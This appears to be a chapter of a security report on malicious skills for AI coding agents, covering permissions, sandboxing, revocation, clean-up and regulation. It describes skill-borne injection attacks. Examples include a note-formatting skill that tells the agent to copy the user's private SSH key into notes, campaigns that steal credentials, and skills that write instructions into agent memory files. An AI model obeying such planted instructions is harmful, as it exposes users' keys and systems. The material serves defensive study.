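A skill normally acts with all the rights of the agent that loads it. The skill format has a header field called allowed-tools, which the Agent Skills specification defines as a list of tools that may run without further approval. Claude with Skills' *Lesson 03*, an unofficial tutorial, explains that Claude Code uses the listed tools without prompting while the skill runs. Unlike a phone permission, the field doesn't limit what the skill can use, because a tool missing from the list may still run if the user or the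 agent's settings allow it.

The specification's example pre-approves every command that begins with "git". Git can upload files to any server that accepts them, so this entry could let a malicious skill send out a project's source code without a permission prompt.

Clients don't have to support the field. The specification calls it experimental and states that support may vary, and Willison (2025) called the whole format "quite heavily under-specified". A product could add a stricter field, but martinp7r's *Frontmatter Compatibility* notes that other products silently ignore such additions. Gandhi and colleagues assume that only the agent's own permission settings provide isolation, and that a tool declaration provides none.

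Permissions are also harder to enforce for each skill than for each app. A phone runs every app as a separate process, so the operating system can identify which one requested the camera. Text from several skills, however, goes into one context, and a single agent carries out the actions the model outputs. When the agent opens a file, the operating system can't identify which skill's text led to that action. It is more practical to set permissions for each session and load only the skills needed for that job.

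### A note-formatting skill and a key file

Suppose a skill for tidying headings in a notes folder also instructs the agent to copy the user's private SSH key from another folder into each note's footer "so that colleagues can verify the author". Anyone with that key may be able to log in to the user's servers. The instruction sounds plausible to someone who doesn't know that a private key should never be shared.

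If the agent has the user's full rights and no approval prompts, the key is safe only if the model refuses the instruction. If the model follows it, the agent will open the key, which sends its contents to the model's provider, and copy them into a note that the user may later share. A model that refuses now may comply after an update.

Claude Code's protection falls between these extremes. According to Anthropic, its file-reading tool requires the user's approval to open anything outside the working folder if the user has chosen Manual mode. But on the Pro, Max and Team plans, sessions start in a mode where a classifier makes most of these decisions instead of the user.

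Suppose the operating system gives the agent access only to the notes folder. An attempt to open the key then fails, whatever the model outputs, and the agent can still tidy the headings.

| Situation | Full rights, no prompts | Access to the notes folder only |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows the line | The key ends up in the note | The key stays closed |
| The model refuses | The key stays closed | The key stays closed |
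| An updated model starts to comply | The key ends up in the note | The key stays closed |
| The user keeps passwords among the notes | The skill can expose them | The skill can expose them |

The limit has to cover every program the agent starts, since a shell command can read a file as easily as the agent's own tool can. It also has to apply to the file a link points to, or a link inside the notes folder could lead to the key. Amazon Q had a flaw of this sort.

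With the narrower grant, a reviewer can ask whether the worst possible action inside the notes folder would be tolerable, instead of having to predict how each future model will interpret the text. The worst action would probably be tolerable if the user has a backup of the folder and keeps no secrets in it.

### Sandboxes, network limits, credentials and allowlists

*SkillGuard* (2026) tested enforced permissions on a larger scale. Its system gives each skill a list of permissions and checks the agent's actions against that list during the session. Across three agents, the success rate of attacks that blended into a skill's normal instructions fell from 35.3% to 20.7%. Such attacks can still succeed when the harmful step uses a permission that the legitimate task also needs.

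Permissions work better when they forbid something that harmless skills never do. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) studied skills whose documentation gets an agent to insert harmful code while it works. A permission-based defence reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, and all 300 harmless skills still completed their tasks because none needed to modify code in that way.

A sandbox can enforce the folder limit in the note example if the agent can't switch it off, as Cursor's agent did in Forever Security's test. Network limits help protect data that the agent is allowed to read. The note formatter needs no connection except the agent's link to its model, so blocking all others would keep even passwords in the notes from reaching an outside server directly. For skills that need the network, a list of approved addresses helps less, because an attacker can have the agent send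 data to their own account on an approved file-sharing or code-hosting service.

Separate credentials limit the damage when the other controls fail. A deployment skill could receive a token that works for one project and expires in an hour, while the user's main cloud keys stay out of the session. Someone has to create and manage these tokens, which is probably why many developers give an agent their own credentials instead.

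Company allowlists would keep out most of ClawHavoc, but an approved extension may still run with full rights, under a model that nobody tested it with. The company could make each approval conditional on the skill's hash, the tested models, and the permitted folders and network addresses. The agent's software would then suspend the approval if any of these changed. After a model update, a skill confined to a folder of notes might need only a few new test runs, while a skill that can move money should wait for a full review.

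## Removal, revocation and warning users

An agent's software can suspend an extension's approval only if it receives a warning that something is wrong with the extension. Ordinary package registries have ways to send such warnings to machines that already have a bad package. But many skills are loose folders of text, and warnings about those usually appear only on the marketplace's website.

### How an ordinary registry withdraws a package

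A registry's first response to a malicious package is to stop offering it. In October 2025 the security company Safety found an npm package called @chatgptclaude_club/claude-code, which contained the real Claude Code plus three extra files that stole prompts and credentials. MyBroadband's *Claude Code trojan found in NPM* (2025) reports that npm removed the package and replaced it with a "security holding package", which prevents anyone else from publishing under that name. By then people had downloaded the package 435 times, and removing it from npm did not affect those copies.

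An advisory gives people who have a copy of the affected software an identifier, a list of affected versions and instructions. For example, OSV's *CVE-2025-52882* covers a flaw in Anthropic's editor extensions and lists versions 0.2.116 to 1.0.23 of the Visual Studio Code extension as vulnerable. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.24, and the extension stores no longer carry the vulnerable versions, according to Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025). Malicious packages get records in the same format, with identifiers that begin with "MAL-". Programs can automatically compare these records with a project's lockfile and alert its owner.

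Some clients also remove the package themselves. Visual Studio Code uninstalls malicious extensions once Microsoft adds them to a block list (*Extension runtime security*). Maetzel (2018) published a list of blocked extensions in *Event-Stream Package Security Update* after an attacker slipped a malicious dependency into the npm package event-stream, and four of those extensions were still on the list the following June. Between January and June 2025, Microsoft (2025) reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code and removed 110.

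Forced removal needs stronger evidence than delisting. When the Eclipse Foundation learned of the flaw in Open VSX's automatic publishing system in 2025, it deactivated 81 extensions as a precaution, although it had found no sign of compromise. Blocking new downloads of probably harmless extensions is a nuisance, but deleting them from every user's editor would have interrupted many people's work.

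### The same steps for a copied skill

ClaudSkills, a directory of more than 116,000 skills, provides two commands for manual installation, one to create a folder and one to download SKILL.md into it. The installation command in Open Skill Index's *Claude Code Plugins System* (2026) clones a repository, copies out the skill's folder and deletes the clone, including the Git history that would have shown the exact commit. The new folder's name includes the repository's name, but a user can rename the folder, and the repository may itself contain a copy of someone else's work.

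If the csv-summary skill, installed this way, turns out to be malicious, the agent keeps loading it. The marketplace can delist the skill, but the user has no reason to visit the listing again. A researcher can publish a warning, but the user's tools have no recorded source or version to compare with it. The client can't check a block list by name either, because so many skills share names.

Delisting a malicious skill may not keep it off the marketplace. ClawHub removed one on 3 February 2026, but Snyk soon found an active variant, clawdhub1, which already had nearly 100 installations.

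Li and colleagues note that the skill framework has no mechanism for sending a revocation to installed copies. They classify this as an open problem that better tooling cannot yet solve. Their example is the skills.sh campaign of July 2026. Vercel and GitHub took the Paperclip skills down within hours of the report, but users still had to delete their own copies by hand, as TechRadar noted in *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

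Claude Code has a partial solution for plugins, which can contain skills. According to Anthropic, users register a marketplace's catalogue with Claude Code before installing plugins from it, so the client knows where each plugin came from. Tangled's *source dump of claude code*, a copy of leaked program code, shows that a marketplace can turn on a setting called forceRemoveDeletedPlugins, which makes Claude Code uninstall any plugin that has disappeared from the catalogue. Claude Code then lists the plugin as "Flagged" until the user dismisses the notice. It skips plugins that only a company's administrator manages.

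This feature existed by April 2026, before the Paperclip campaign, so it is an exception to the finding rather than a response to it. No registry or client appears to have added an equivalent for loose skill folders since. The plugin feature also reacts to any delisting, whether the plugin was malicious or its author had retired it.

A registry could revoke loose skills by publishing a signed list of the hashes of known malicious files, and the client would check installed skills against it every day. In the Paperclip campaign, Zenity Labs found that all seven copies of the malicious setup guide were identical byte for byte, so one hash would have identified every copy, including those in other people's repositories. An attacker could evade the list by changing one character in the next version, but the list would still identify copies of the earlier version on users' machines.

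The client should disable a matching skill and explain why, rather than delete it, because some verdicts will be wrong. In March 2026 the company Socket failed a skill called "remove", which uninstalls a speech program. The audit on skills.sh (2026) labels the skill high-severity malware, but its explanation states that there is no evidence of malicious activity. A person should confirm such a verdict before any client receives it.

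### What survives uninstallation

Even a perfect revocation system would only remove the extension. By then, the extension may have changed other things on the machine.

A skill can write to the memory and rules files that an agent reads at the start of each session. Li and colleagues point out that the agent can't tell a line the user wrote from one a skill inserted. The user may not be able to either. In a shared project, the Git history shows who added each line of AGENTS.md and when, but a personal memory file often has no history.

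Start-up entries are easier to recognise but can run without the agent. Unit 42 found ClawHub skills posing as automatic updaters that registered scheduled jobs to keep the attackers' connection alive after the user had removed the skill. According to Help Net Security, the tampered Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace installed a start-up file with an Apple-style name on Macs, a job that runs at every restart on Linux, and a scheduled task called SysMon on Windows. The connection to the attackers' server stayed open after the user closed the editor, and the malware retried a failed connection about once a minute. If Cursor had used a block list like Microsoft's, the extension would have been removed from the editor, but these scripts would have kept running and users might have thought they were safe.

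Stolen credentials work from anywhere, so no change to the user's machine can disable them. Even changing the credentials may not be enough. Knostic reports malicious Visual Studio Code extensions that plant a backdoor in the victim's GitHub account, which remains after the user changes the password, revokes the token and removes the extension.

| What remains | Where to look | What to do |
|---|---|---|
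| Added instructions | Memory files, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md | Compare with an older copy and delete unexplained lines |
| Hooks and MCP servers | Agent settings in the home folder and in each project | Delete entries that nobody can account for |
| Start-up entries | Scheduled tasks, start-up folders, running programs | Stop the program, then delete the entry and its script |
| Remote access | The machine's list of accepted SSH keys | Remove the attacker's key and check the login records |
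| Stolen credentials | Every service the machine could reach | Revoke them and issue new ones |
| Access added to online accounts | Each account's SSH keys, tokens and authorised apps | Remove anything the user didn't create |
| Copies of the skill | Other repositories, colleagues' machines, backups | Search by file hash as well as by name |

### Cleaning up in the right order

Cursor told users they could quickly check for the tampered extension by searching their accepted SSH keys for one labelled "svc-telemetry". It told them to isolate any affected machine, remove the key, the start-up entries and the running programs, and consider rebuilding the machine. They were then to replace their credentials from a trusted system. Cursor also supplied clean-up scripts for macOS and Windows that report an error if anything remains. According to Mynavi News, Cursor called for a complete rebuild if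 users could not confirm that a machine was safe, for instance because a script had failed.

The test is convenient, but it reports "machine not impacted" whenever the label is missing, and an attacker who had logged in could have renamed the key. That was unlikely here, given the errors in the malware, but checking the SSH records for logins with that key, as Phorion advises, is a useful second test.

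For a malicious skill, a sound order would be:

1. Disconnect the machine and stop every agent session. Don't ask the affected agent to do the cleaning, since it may still be following the harmful text.
2. From another computer, revoke every credential that the machine could reach and issue new ones. Check each account for access that the user didn't grant.
3. Save copies of the skill, the agent's settings and the logs, which may show what ran and when.
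4. Delete the skill from every folder where an agent could load it.
5. Inspect memory files, rules files, hooks, MCP servers and start-up entries.
6. Rebuild the machine if malicious code ran, or if nobody can rule that out. Restore only files that somebody has checked, because an old settings folder could bring a malicious hook back.
7. Search shared repositories for copies and for changes the agent made, and warn colleagues.

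Cursor lists replacing credentials as the last step, but a user with a second computer has no reason to wait, since an attacker can use the old credentials in the meantime. It is more important not to enter the new credentials on a machine that may still be infected.

Some users can avoid a rebuild. Zenity advises treating the agent and its host as compromised if the malicious code ran, and otherwise investigating the installation as an exposure. Many users of the Paperclip skills may have had the files without running the malware. Zenity suggests searching network logs for requests to the attacker's server. Companies often keep such logs, but individuals seldom do.

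Clean-up tools also need checking. ClawHub flagged as suspicious a skill that uninstalls OpenClaw, and according to its audit, the skill's optional backup may include saved access keys. A user who ran the skill after an attack with the backup on could delete the agent but leave the keys in a new folder.

### Whether inventories list skills

A company that learns of a malicious skill first has to find out who has it. For ordinary software, it can search its bills of materials. The two main formats for these now cover AI models as well. SPDX 3.0 can describe both models and datasets, and CycloneDX has had an entry type for machine-learning models since 2023.

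Neither SPDX 3.0 nor CycloneDX 1.7, released in October 2025, has a dedicated type for a skill or a prompt. Both can still record a SKILL.md as a file with its hash and a local MCP server as an application, and CycloneDX can record a remote server as a service with its address. But without an agreed convention, two tools may describe the same skill differently, and a search across both inventories could miss it. Tools that build the inventory from lockfiles will also overlook a folder that somebody copied into their home directory.

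A useful inventory would therefore come from scanning the machines themselves. It would list each skill, rules file, hook and MCP server, along with its location, hash, source (if known) and the agents that load it. It should include every file in a skill's folder, not only SKILL.md.

### Identifiers for malicious instructions

The CVE system assigns numbers to vulnerabilities in products, and it already covers a case of malicious instructions in a legitimate product. CVE-2025-8217 identifies the Amazon Q release that contained the disk-wiping prompt. A CVE number suits a compromised product because users can replace the bad versions with a fixed one. It can also identify a flaw in the agent that loads the instructions, like those Donenfeld and Vanunu found in Claude Code, but it won't identify the malicious projects that exploit the flaw.

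A skill written to steal passwords has no patched version, so a malware record fits it better than a vulnerability record. Coverage is uneven, however. Zenity's timeline of the Paperclip campaign lists identifiers for the attacker's two Python packages (MAL-2026-10484 and MAL-2026-10869) but none for the skills, which had far more recorded installations.

An OSV record can refer to a range of commits in a Git repository, which would describe the Paperclip skills well enough. The main difficulty is matching the record to a copy that no longer shows which repository and commit it came from. Adding file hashes to the record would help if clients checked for them.

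Security companies have built their own lists. OpenSourceMalware keeps threat records for AI skills, and Koi adds what it finds on ClawHub to its Clawdex database. Socket's audits give each skill an identifier that begins "pkg:socket/skills-sh", followed by the repository, the skill's name and a version. This identifier follows the general package-URL format but uses Socket's own prefix. The format can already identify a folder at a particular GitHub commit, so companies could adopt a common identifier for many skills without waiting for a new standard.

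### Who has to warn users

Cursor could warn people directly because its users have accounts. A directory that lets people download a text file without logging in has no email addresses for them. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes notices on its blog and on X, messages inside the editor, and emails. Where credentials had leaked, Cursor sent team administrators a list of the keys to replace and asked the issuing services to revoke them.

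The European Union now requires some of these warnings. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers software that a business supplies on the EU market. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. An incident counts as severe if it could lead to malicious code running on users' systems.

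The duty applies to many extension publishers. A company that offers a free extension as part of a paid service is still acting commercially, so another attack like those on Amazon Q or Nx Console would probably trigger the duty. Cursor's incident came seven weeks after the duty began. Cursor didn't make the tampered extension, but it makes the editor, and the Act treats remote services that a product needs for one of its functions as part of the product, which arguably includes the marketplace.

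Marketplaces that only host other people's work have lighter obligations. Under the Act's recitals, hosting software on an open repository doesn't in itself amount to placing it on the market. A marketplace that supplies extensions commercially could count as a distributor. From December 2027, distributors must tell the manufacturer about vulnerabilities they learn of, and the authorities if the risk is significant, but this duty doesn't require them to warn users.

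Most free skills are probably outside the Act. It exempts open-source software that its author doesn't monetise, and it defines software as computer code, which may exclude a skill written entirely in prose. A court could rule otherwise if a company ships the skill as part of a commercial agent, since the text then helps determine what the product does.

The Act also relies on the manufacturer being honest. In ClawHavoc and the Paperclip campaign, the publisher was the attacker and so was unlikely to notify anyone. In such cases, the marketplace or the agent's maker has to warn users. The agent's maker is better placed to do this because its software is already on the user's machine and can read the skill folders there, wherever the skills came from.
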